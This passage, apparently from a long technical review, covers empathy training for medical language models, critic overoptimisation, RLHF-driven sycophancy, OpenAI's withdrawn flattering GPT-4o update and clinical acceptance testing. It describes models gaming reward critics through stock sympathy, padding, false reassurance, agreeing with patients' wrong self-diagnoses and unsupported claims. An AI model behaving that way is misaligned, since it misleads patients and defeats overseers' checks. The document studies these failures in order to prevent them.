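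If cold training can improve a model, it isn't a neutral baseline. Suppose a model is 80% accurate before fine-tuning, 76% after training on unedited replies, 80% after cold training and 72% after warm training. Warmth lowers accuracy by 8 points compared with the cold model, but by only 4 compared with the model trained on unedited replies. The other 4 points come from fine-tuning on those conversations. Both teams' results could then be correct. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth.

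**The amount of training** matters too. Shi and colleagues' models were each trained on about five times as many conversations as those in the *Nature* study, counting repeats, and at twice the learning rate. Their models were also small, and in the *Nature* study only the smallest warm model lost general knowledge. Neither team ran the other's control, so nobody knows how training on untouched replies would affect GPT-4o or how training on cold ones would affect Qwen3 8B.

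Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that both teams trained. In the preprint, its warm version lost almost no accuracy on plain questions but 13 points when the user was sad. The dispute over this model is therefore about the effect of sadness, but Shi and colleagues tested their ShareGPT models only on questions without added emotion.

The two studies' results may differ as much because of their tests as because of their training. A model answering a multiple-choice question has little room to reassure anyone or soften a correction. Ibrahim and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and their largest loss on MedQA with free-text answers. Shi and colleagues kept MedQA as multiple choice, so they may have missed some of the loss. Medical-o1 partly answers this objection, because it requires written answers and the warm models still did about as well on it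 as the no-tone models.

Answer format also makes the maths results hard to interpret. Before any training, Llama 8B solved 77% of GSM8K problems in the preprint and 39% in Shi and colleagues' tests, which required a bare number in a fixed format. Some of the 14-point drop after no-tone training may reflect how much working the model wrote out rather than its ability at maths.

The two sycophancy tests measure mostly different things. Shi and colleagues asked about contested opinions, so agreeing with the user was not a factual error. The original Llama already sided with the user 96% of the time, so warmth could raise that rate by at most four percentage points. Their test therefore can't refute the finding that warm models endorse more false beliefs about facts.

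The scoring method also affects which errors are counted. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a student asks which charity grew out of a 1961 newspaper article, "The Forgotten Prisoners". The adaptive DeepSeek model correctly names Amnesty International but gets the article's date and subject wrong. A test that checks only the final answer would count this as correct. A similar test of clinical answers would miss a wrong dose given with the right diagnosis, even though the dose could harm the patient.

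Except on Disinfo, the *Nature* study left refusals out of its error rates, which could have exaggerated its medical result. According to the preprint, the original Llama 70B refused 633 of 14,000 MedQA prompts, while its warm version refused only 50. If the original had skipped the hardest questions, it would look more accurate than it was. But refusals can't account for the overall effect, because Qwen 32B lost more accuracy than Llama 70B in every column of the table above, even though its original version refused only 32 prompts and its warm version 64.

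The missing experiment is fairly simple. A team would have GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warm, a neutral and a cold style, then train the same models on each version and on the originals. The difference between models trained on the original and neutral replies would measure the effect of rewriting, and the difference between those trained on the neutral and warm replies would measure the effect of warmth.

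### Asking for warmth in a prompt

Prompting a model to be warm can also separate the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning, because a model can't forget anything without training. Shi and colleagues compared eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 8B, including a "global warmth" prompt from Ibrahim and colleagues. "Selective empathy" limited warmth to emotional topics, and "accuracy first" allowed it only where it wouldn't compromise the facts.

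| Model | Prompt | MedQA | Medical-o1 | CounselBench (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Minimal | 75.6% | 60.9% | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Extreme empathy | 74.4% | 62.1% | 4.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Global warmth | 73.2% | 63.3% | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Selective empathy | 76.2% | 61.9% | 3.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy first | 76.6% | 61.4% | 3.79 |
| Llama 8B | Minimal | 55.0% | 43.4% | 3.47 |
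| Llama 8B | Extreme empathy | 51.6% | 33.7% | 4.69 |
| Llama 8B | Global warmth | 42.6% | 21.7% | 4.67 |
| Llama 8B | Selective empathy | 61.8% | 46.0% | 3.64 |
| Llama 8B | Accuracy first | 58.6% | 46.7% | 3.78 |

The global warmth prompt halved Llama's score on Medical-o1. Distribution shift from fine-tuning can't explain that drop, so the result is some of the best evidence for Ibrahim and colleagues' position, even though their critics reported it. The same prompt had little effect on GPT-4o-mini's medical scores, but it lowered that model's TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%. Exact matching may have caused part of the TriviaQA drop, because it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

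The preprint's own results with this prompt were also mixed. On plain questions, Llama 70B's accuracy rose by 4 points and Qwen 32B's fell by 4. When a sad user stated a false belief, Llama's accuracy fell by 4 points and Qwen's by 10.

The accuracy-first prompt raised both medical scores and the empathy score in both models. The gains were small for GPT-4o-mini, and neither model became nearly as empathetic as it did under the extreme prompt. So a modest increase in empathy doesn't have to reduce medical accuracy if the instructions also prioritize accuracy. The selective prompt was less dependable. It told the model not to add unnecessary warmth, and GPT-4o-mini became less empathetic even in counselling, where warmth was appropriate.

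### When the question itself carries emotion

The woman on warfarin is tired and in pain when she writes, and the tone of a patient's message can affect a model's accuracy even if the model hasn't been trained to be warm. Shi and colleagues built EMOFACT to measure this. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their tests and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one, without changing the question or its correct answer. This gave eight versions of each question, or 13,312 in all. A typical desperate sentence was "Please. I'm begging you. I need help."

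They ran the original Llama and DeepSeek models and the versions trained on the smaller, test-like dataset. The table gives accuracy on Medical-o1.

| Model | No emotion | With emotion (average) | Emotion before the question | Emotion after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 43% | 29% | 42% | 17% |
| Llama, warm | 53% | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama, adaptive | 50% | 46% | 48% | 45% |
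| DeepSeek, original | 51% | 45% | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek, warm | 51% | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| DeepSeek, adaptive | 44% | 47% | 47% | 47% |

Accuracy fell in five of the six cases, and it fell most for the original Llama when the emotional sentence came last. This model sometimes directed the user to crisis support without answering the medical question, so a patient who ended a drug question with "please, I'm desperate" might not be warned about bleeding. Desperate sentences lowered the model's score by 18 points, angry ones by 17, sad ones by 14 and happy ones by only 4.

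Scores on the multiple-choice MedQA changed by no more than 4 points on average, another sign that multiple-choice tests can miss problems that appear in written answers. Emotion did improve honesty on MASK in all six cases.

Warm training didn't make the models more sensitive to emotion here. The warm Llama lost 4 points, while the original lost 14. This seems to contradict Ibrahim and colleagues, whose warm Llama did much worse with sad users. But the models here had been trained on questions from Medical-o1's training set, and 100 questions per model leave a wide margin of error. A direct test would be to run EMOFACT on models trained on warm and no-tone ShareGPT data.

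EMOFACT suggests an easy check for a team building a critic. The team can include each medical question in the test set twice, once in plain words and once with an emotional sentence at the end. The critic's correctness score should fall sharply for a reply that comforts the patient but doesn't answer the question.

### Reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could affect accuracy in different ways. A fine-tuned model picks up any weaknesses in the replies it copies. A model trained by reinforcement learning doesn't imitate old ChatGPT replies, but it will lose qualities the reward doesn't measure if that raises the score.

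In one attempt to measure whether training for empathy reduces accuracy, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,000 emotional scenarios. They used PERM's reward for three parts of empathy, along with its added quality score, and tested the model after 500 training steps.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 61% | 63% |
| Medical-o1 | 36% | 35% |
| TriviaQA | 35% | 29% |
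| MASK honesty | 26% | 20% |
| TruthfulQA | 77% | 77% |
| GSM8K | 87% | 87% |
| Disagreeing with the user's opinion | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| CounselBench empathy (1–5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |

Empathy improved and medical accuracy barely changed, but factual recall and honesty fell. Recall fell by about 30 of TriviaQA's 500 questions and honesty by seven or eight of MASK's 125, so the fall in honesty could easily be chance. Shi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary because it covers one model and one run. It also lacks the kind of control they had asked of Ibrahim and colleagues, which here would be a second run on the same scenarios with a reward that ignores empathy. Without that run, it is unclear whether the losses came from the empathy reward or simply from 500 steps of training on emotional conversation.

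The reward did little to protect factual accuracy. The judge, here the nine-billion-parameter model GLM-4-9B, scored accuracy without a reference answer, as in the original PERM. The result therefore suggests that rewarding empathy is risky when correctness is only weakly protected, but a critic that scores both properly might produce a different result.

### Rewarding both qualities at once

For future work, Shi and colleagues propose rewards that score empathy and task correctness together. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest either such rewards or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

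Some evidence suggests that a model can become warmer without becoming more compliant with harmful requests. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats warmth and this kind of compliance as two directions in a model's internal activity. If the directions nearly coincide, pushing the model towards one also pushes it towards the other. They overlapped strongly in Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning but only slightly in the Mistral and Qwen models. The paper's full method made the models warmer and safer, but their MMLU scores dropped modestly. However, refusing a harmful request is a different skill from correcting a worried patient about ibuprofen.

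Recent work on emotional support has mostly refined the empathy side of the reward:

- *Empathy-R1* (2025) combines a reward for following a set reasoning format with a trained reward model's verdict on the quality of the answer.
- *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) rewards a model for predicting the right emotional stance and for addressing the patient's particular concerns.
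- *MICA* (2026) scores how far each reply reduces the user's remaining need for three kinds of empathy: understanding, emotional and practical.
- *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses similar dimensions and changes their weights as the conversation develops.

None of these reward terms checks a medical claim against a reference answer.

Doctor-R1, the interviewing model described earlier, comes closer, because its reward covers both accuracy and empathy. Removing the weights on empathy and humility didn't make it safer, so rewarding empathy didn't visibly reduce safety in that one model. But its judge's accuracy scores agreed poorly with physicians' scores.

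A proper test would train three versions of the same model on the same patient questions, one with a reward for correctness, one with a reward for empathy and one with both. Each version would need several training runs, because a difference of a few points in a single run could be luck. Clinicians would then mark free-text answers to plain questions, questions from distressed patients and questions that include a false belief. If the model trained on both rewards matched the correctness-only model on all three kinds of question while showing more empathy, the trade-off would be avoidable, at least for that model. If it fell behind only when patients were distressed or mistaken, that would support Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation, because those are the cases in which a kind reply is most likely to agree with the patient.

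## How the trained model exploits errors in the critic

A critic can be accurate on average and still be a poor guide for training. Average accuracy describes how well the critic scores replies drawn at random, but training makes the highest-scoring replies more common. A reply can score highly because it is good or because the critic overrates it, and the more strongly the model is trained to raise its scores, the more overrated replies it produces.

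### Keeping the best of many replies

Best-of-n sampling shows the effect without any training. A model writes n replies to one question, the critic scores them, and the patient gets the reply with the highest score. Suppose each score is the reply's true quality plus a random error, and both have a standard deviation of one point. The best of 16 replies will then score about 2.5 points above average, but half of that gain is error that happened to favour the reply.

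*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, for errors of this kind, the real share of the gain in score is the variance of true quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. If the standard deviation of the error is half that of true quality, 80% of the gain is real. Under this rule, the chosen reply still gets better as the number of candidate replies, n, grows, but by less than its score suggests.

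Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose the critic scores 99% of replies correctly, and the true quality of those replies has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% tell a patient that a dangerous symptom is harmless. Their true quality is −2, but the critic scores them 6. Averaged over all replies, the critic's scores are only 0.08 points too high.

| Replies sampled | Chance that at least one is falsely reassuring | Average score of the chosen reply | Its average true quality |
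|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.39 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.72 | −0.35 |

Sampling 16 replies and choosing the one the critic scores highest helps the patient. With 100 samples, the top score nearly doubles again, but the patient would do better with a reply picked at random. A test set of 300 replies would contain only about three of the bad replies that the critic overrates, so the critic could easily pass its tests.

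### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how a policy exploits its critic as optimisation continues. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller critics on labels from this model, optimised a policy against each critic, and scored the results with the large model. The critic's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

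If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, the true score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d × (α − γ × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − γ × log d)

Here α sets the early gain and γ sets how fast the critic's errors reduce it. With α at 1 and γ at 0.25, best-of-n performs best at d = 2, which takes about 150 replies per question, and the gain falls to zero at d = 4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

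Larger critics and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, critics of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy wrote better replies to begin with, but it reached its peak at almost the same distance from the starting model.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the peak true gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. The study used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and trained critics of up to four billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew roughly with √(log M). In the simplest form of that law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only 41%. √(log M) fitted the results far better than √M (R² of 0.992 against 0.803), but only slightly better than log M (0.990). The trend held even when random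 noise flipped a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues' theory matters for setting the KL penalty because the KL divergence that a critic can support also grows only with log M. A team that doubles its labels therefore can't safely train for twice as long. But they tested selecting and reweighting replies from fixed sets of 8,192 per question, and didn't train a policy.

Both studies measure how far a critic's scores differ from those of the model that labelled its training data, but not mistakes in the labels themselves, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If clinicians miss an error in a kind reply, the "true" score contains the same mistake, and the critic is less accurate than these curves suggest even before overoptimisation begins.

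### What it looks like in replies to patients

The table shows five ways the trained model can exploit errors in a critic that scores correctness and empathy. The replies are invented, and all answer the woman on warfarin.

| Form | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sympathy | "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Your feelings are completely valid." | The empathy score stays high when the same opening goes on a reply to a different patient |
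| Length | Six paragraphs about back pain, with the ibuprofen warning in the fifth | Word counts and scores rise together, but clinicians' marks don't |
| False reassurance | "Try not to worry, pain like this is almost always harmless." | Clinicians mark the urgency as too low, and deleting the sentence lowers the empathy score |
| Agreement with a wrong self-diagnosis | "You know your own body, and a pulled muscle sounds right." | The advice changes when the patient leaves out her own theory |
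| Facts the critic can't check | "Trials have shown that three days of ibuprofen is safe with warfarin." | Replies contain more specific claims, and the sources don't support them |

The critic rewards stock sympathy because, in the training data, "I'm so sorry" often appears in replies that also respond to the patient's situation. The critic can therefore predict raters' scores fairly well from the phrase alone. The phrase is also much easier for a policy to produce than a remark specific to the patient, such as one about her three nights without sleep.

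Length is the best documented of the five. Besides the Echo-N1 case described earlier, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies in other experiments at OpenAI write very long answers where short ones would have been better. They explain that if longer answers are always better in the training data, a critic will keep scoring longer answers higher even at lengths where they are no longer better.

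False reassurance is harder to catch because it can raise the empathy score without lowering the correctness score. For example, the statement that back pain is "almost always harmless" may be true in general but still be the wrong thing to tell a patient who takes a blood thinner and whose pain has kept her awake for three nights.

### Why preference training rewards agreement

Agreeing with a user's wrong self-diagnosis is a form of sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out mathematically when preference training makes sycophancy more common.

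If training worked perfectly, it would produce the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. This policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by e^(reward/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Agreement with a false belief therefore becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(reward/β) is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. When a strong penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, comparing the average rewards is enough.

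Suppose the woman on warfarin writes that she is sure she has just pulled a muscle, and she is wrong. The starting model agrees with her in 30% of its replies. The critic scores every reply that agrees with her 0.1 points higher than every reply that corrects her. It would learn this if raters chose agreement 52.5% of the time, a bias that would be hard to see in the labels. The optimal policy then agrees with her in 54% of its replies when β is 0.1, and in 76% when β is 0.05.

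The size of the change also depends on the starting model. If it agreed in only 1% of its replies, the same gap in scores would raise that to 2.7% with β at 0.1. Training adds less sycophancy to a model that already knows the medicine well.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two replies' scores equals the log-odds that raters choose the first over the second. Some pairs in the preference data contain one agreeing reply and one correcting reply. If the critic fits the data exactly, the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply in these pairs equals the gap between the two groups' average scores. When this average is positive, the critic rewards agreement, and at least some mild optimisation against it will increase sycophancy. If the critic fits imperfectly, the same conclusion requires the average to exceed a margin that depends on the size of the misfit.

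Log-odds give great weight to one-sided choices. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing is plainly dangerous. Overall, they choose agreement 54% of the time, but the average log-odds are slightly negative. Clear verdicts from clinicians on dangerous cases can therefore offset a mild preference for agreement elsewhere. This protection may fail under stronger optimisation, because a few agreeing replies with very high scores can then dominate.

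Shapira and colleagues tested the link between reward scores and sycophancy on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling selected more sycophantic replies on those questions and less sycophantic replies on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT version.

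These results support the claim that biased scores lead to biased behaviour. They don't test whether raters' biases lead to biased scores, because the experiments begin with finished reward models and don't measure the raters' preferences. For evidence about raters, Shapira and colleagues cite Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people tend to choose replies that match the user's beliefs even after allowing for truthfulness. Most of the scores in the experiments favoured correction, so preference training doesn't have to produce sycophancy.

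The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. For each question, the penalty is the smallest that keeps agreement from rising above the starting model's rate. In the warfarin example it is 0.1, which brings agreement back from 54% to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other policy that keeps agreement within this limit is closer to what ordinary training would have produced. A single penalty for all questions is more practical, and they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

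The minimal penalty was not tested against a cruder one to see whether it preserves more of the benefits of training. It also leaves the starting model's 30% rate unchanged, which is far too high for a dangerous belief. And it needs a detector to identify when the patient's belief is false and when a reply endorses it. A policy could learn to evade the detector with soft endorsements, such as "that's certainly possible."

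Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question rates the answers, because that person holds the mistaken belief. If they are right, this is another reason not to let patients judge whether replies to their own messages are correct.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update trained with an added reward for pleasing users. The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

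The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse because it can favour agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous."

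The model's scores on OpenAI's standard tests were fine, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the model. It has since called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the feedback signal. The explanation fits the QuarkMed result described earlier, in which a reward model trained on likes and dislikes undid most of a gain in medical accuracy. In both cases the original reward remained but had less influence on the total.

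### Facts the critic can't check

A critic can judge a claim about warfarin only if its training covered the drug or it can look the drug up. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that a reward model that can do neither gives unfamiliar material the score that such material usually received in its training data. If experts wrote the good replies and filled them with details unfamiliar to the critic, it will learn to score unfamiliar details highly, including invented ones.

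To avoid this, they trained a critic on replies from the critic's own base model. That model usually gets facts wrong when it writes about unfamiliar topics, so the critic learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores. They compared this critic with one trained on GPT-3.5's replies, using each to train a Llama 2 model to write short biographies and plot summaries.

| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
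|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| Critic trained on GPT-3.5's replies | 53% | 54% |
| Critic trained on its own base model's replies | 64% | 80% |

The best model wrote far fewer false statements, partly by giving less detail about subjects it had learned little about. Leaving out detail is sensible when the subject is an obscure film, but a medical reply that omits a drug interaction because the critic has low confidence in it could harm someone. A team using this method would therefore also need to score omissions.

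A perfectly accurate reward can still cause this problem if it covers only part of the reply. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to search medical guidelines, drug data and research abstracts, summarise the evidence with citations, and then answer an exam question. They first fine-tuned it on examples with well-supported citations. They then trained one version with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer, and another with a reward that also covered the evidence.

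| Training | Exam accuracy | Claims without valid support | Match with physicians' key evidence (0–100) | HealthBench safety | HealthBench communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 | 50.5 | 57.2 |
| Reward for the answer only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 | 51.3 | 55.1 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 | 64.5 | 62.8 |

Rewarding only the answer made the model better at exams but nearly doubled the share of claims with no citation or with one that didn't support them. The model had learned to answer from memory and add the evidence afterwards. When the researchers replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant text, the model trained only on answers lost 5 points of accuracy, while the one trained with the full reward lost 17.

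In the researchers' illustration, a model correctly recommends a heart drug but gives the reduction in events as 38%, when it was 14% in the trial. A clinician who believes the larger figure might trust the drug too much and monitor the patient less closely or dismiss other treatments.

Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate each version on five qualities. Training for the answer alone lowered factual support from 3.25 to 2.82 out of 5, but the average of all five rose from 3.42 to 3.65 because correctness, relevance and consistency improved. The average alone would have hidden the drop in factual support.

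A separate, smaller model estimates how strongly each claim's own citations support it, and the full reward depends mainly on whether every claim scores above 0.7. If they all do, the reply gets half the average of those scores, plus 1 point if the answer is correct. If any claim falls short, the reply loses 0.25 points and gets nothing for a correct answer. Two smaller terms reward relevant searches and discourage excessive ones.

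If we ignore those smaller terms, a wrong answer whose claims all score 0.9 gets a reward of 0.45, while a correct answer with one invented claim gets −0.25. Without the gate, the correct answer with the invented claim would get 0.75, more than the wrong answer. Unsupported claims rose from 4.7% to 12.8% when Chen and colleagues removed only the gate, and to 28.5% when they removed every reward for faithful evidence.

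The full version also did better on safety and communication, although none of its rewards measured tone. GPT-5.5 judged both the claims and the HealthBench replies, and physicians who checked its judgements of the claims agreed with it closely (kappa 0.82). The method checks whether a source supports what the reply says, so a reply to a patient can pass while omitting a vital warning, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The method also relies on exam questions with known answers, which most patients' questions don't have.

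### What the remedies can and can't do

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the **KL penalty** acted like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting model, but at any given distance from that model, the true score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The penalty also does little to discourage phrases that the starting model already uses. If one reply in ten contains "I'm sure it's nothing serious" and training raises that to every reply, the KL divergence is only about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.23 points from the reward, but an empathy critic could add much more for the phrase.

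**Length control** corrects only one bias. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on a reward model with two heads, one of which captures the effect of length so that the other can score the rest. This helps when a policy pads its replies, but not when it gives a short false reassurance. Telling the woman to avoid naproxen and aspirin as well as ibuprofen takes extra words, so a team needs to check that the correction doesn't also remove rewards for complete advice.

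Miao and colleagues propose **information-theoretic reward modelling**, which tries to remove irrelevant features without naming them in advance. They train the critic to compress each question and reply into a small internal representation that keeps what predicts the raters' choices and discards as much else as possible. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that replies that exploited the critic lay far from the SFT model's replies in this representation.

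This gives a team a warning sign during training. The researchers flag a reply if a statistical test finds it further from the SFT replies than chance would explain, and a rising share of flagged replies suggests that it is time to stop training. They also penalise such replies in the reward, which they consider less restrictive than the usual KL penalty. The method did better than a standard reward model in their comparisons, which were judged by GPT-4.

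Compression can't remove a bias that the raters share. If raters consistently mark reassuring replies higher, reassurance predicts their choices and the critic will keep it. The warning sign may also miss stock sympathy, because it is common in SFT replies.

Using several critics can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose four critics give a falsely reassuring reply a score of 6 and a fifth gives it −2. Using the lowest score as the reward removes the incentive to write the reply, whereas using the average, 4.4, leaves most of the incentive in place. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which combining critics reduced overoptimisation, though one of them, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), found that it didn't eliminate the problem. Critics trained on the same labels will often share errors, so adding a sixth critic trained on those labels may help less than adding one trained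 on labels from different raters or on different replies.

LLM judges need a different version of this idea, because a policy can learn to satisfy the wording of the criteria without writing a better reply. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each training step so that the list keeps changing. In a medical rubric, the safety criteria should stay in at every step. *RubricArmor*'s own method looks for faults in the criteria and repairs them before training.

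**Retrieval-based fact checks** give the critic information it lacks, but they take time. Kang and colleagues found their checker too slow and expensive to score every reply during reinforcement learning, so they used it to label the critic's training data instead. MedAgent-R1 avoids much of the time and expense by checking claims only against passages the model has already retrieved. Neither approach helps if the source is out of date or doesn't apply to the patient, and neither assesses tone.

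**Fresh labels on the policy's own replies** address the problem most directly, because people then judge the kind of reply that the critic has begun to overrate. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate that dividing training into k rounds, with a new critic for each, raises the final true score by γ × d × log k. Using four rounds instead of one adds 1.39 × γ × d, and going from four to eight adds only half that amount. The estimate is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that each new critic is as good as the first.

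Retraining a medical critic requires clinicians to mark the new replies for correctness and urgency. If the only new labels come from patients who found the reassurance comforting, the next critic will reward that reassurance too.

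## Judging the finished model before patients use it

During training, a model has thousands of chances to learn responses that the reward model scores too highly, so those scores can't show whether the finished model is ready for patients. The team needs a separate acceptance test with new questions, graded by clinicians who labelled none of the reward model's training data. The test also can't use an LLM judge that supplied the training reward.

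The test compares the new model with the one it would replace. The new model must meet two conditions, so greater empathy can't make up for too many errors. Its error rate may exceed the old model's by no more than a margin the team set in advance, and readers who don't know which model wrote each reply must find the new model's replies more empathetic.

### How many questions the test needs

Statisticians call the first condition a non-inferiority test. The new model passes only if the results rule out an increase in errors as large as the margin. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small test will often miss a difference even when the new model is much worse.

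Suppose the old model makes errors in 10% of its replies and the team sets a margin of three percentage points. It accepts a 5% risk of passing a model that is three points worse, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as accurate as the old model. If p is the error rate, the number of questions for each model is

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The formula gives about 1,240 questions for each model if the two answer different questions. If the old model then makes 124 errors, the new one passes only if it makes 136 or fewer.

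Testing both models on the same questions usually takes fewer questions, because those that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in error rates. The team replaces 2 × p × (1 − p) with the proportion of questions that only one model gets wrong. If the models share half their errors, each is wrong alone on 5% of questions, so the proportion is 10% and the test needs about 690 questions. Two versions of one model will probably share many errors, but the team should check this in a pilot.

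The empathy comparison can be smaller. If readers prefer the new model in 60% of the comparisons without a tie, about 155 of these give an 80% chance of detecting the preference, again with a 5% risk of error. If they prefer it in only 55%, the test needs about 620.

Small losses can also add up over several releases. A model whose error rate is two percentage points higher than its predecessor's may well pass, and five such releases would raise the rate from 10% to 20%. The team should therefore compare each new model with the first approved version as well as the latest.

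### A stricter limit for dangerous errors

A margin of three percentage points may be acceptable for harmless errors, such as the wrong year for a drug's approval. But if 1% of the old model's replies contain a dangerous error, the same margin would allow that rate to rise to 4% in the new model. A margin of half a point is more reasonable, but it requires about 4,900 questions per model if the models answer different questions, or about 2,500 if they answer the same questions and share half their dangerous errors.

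Setting an absolute limit on dangerous errors in a set of high-risk questions takes less work. If a model makes no dangerous errors in 600 replies, the team can be 95% confident that its true error rate on such questions is below 0.5%. But a model with a true rate of 0.2% would still fail about 70% of the time by making at least one dangerous error. A larger set that permits a few errors would fail fewer good models. Clinicians should still review every dangerous error and rate its severity before learning which model wrote the reply.

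### What the test set must contain

The test set needs several versions of the same medical question, because a model can give the right answer to a calm patient and the wrong one to a frightened or mistaken patient.

| Kind of question | Example | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for back pain until the weekend?" | Rules out ibuprofen and similar painkillers, and suggests what to ask a pharmacist about |
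| With distress | The same, then "I haven't slept for three nights and I'm desperate." | Gives the same advice and acknowledges how she feels |
| With a false belief | The same, then "I'm sure a few days can't hurt." | Corrects the belief |
| With both | The same, then both sentences | Corrects the belief kindly |
| Emergency | "I take warfarin, my back hurts and my legs have gone numb." | Sends her to emergency care at once |
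| Sympathy out of place | "What is warfarin for?" | Answers without commiserating |

The added sentences come after the question, where EMOFACT found the largest drop in accuracy. The emergencies also need to be paired with cases that sound alarming but aren't urgent. Otherwise, a model that sends everyone to hospital would score perfectly.

The new model should pass the test on each of the first four kinds separately, because an average could hide a loss among distressed patients. This makes the test harder to pass. A model as accurate as the old one, with an 80% chance of passing each part, could have as little as a 41% chance of passing all four. Raising the chance for each part to 95% brings the chance of passing all four to about 80%, but requires about 1,200 questions instead of 690, each in four versions.

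### What HealthBench measures

A team that can't write thousands of questions can use HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed (*Medmarks*, 2026).

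Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In one example from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. In another, a reply loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. The score is the total divided by the maximum possible, so good advice elsewhere in a reply can offset a dangerous sentence.

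The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists five categories of criteria: accuracy, completeness, contextual understanding, communication quality and instruction-following. The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergency referrals and adapting explanations to the reader's expertise. Empathy is neither a category nor a theme. The communication score seems to reflect some of it, since Doctor-R1's score fell when its developers removed the reward for empathy and humility. But a clear, well-organised reply that ignored a patient's distress could still score well, so HealthBench can't replace the blinded comparison.

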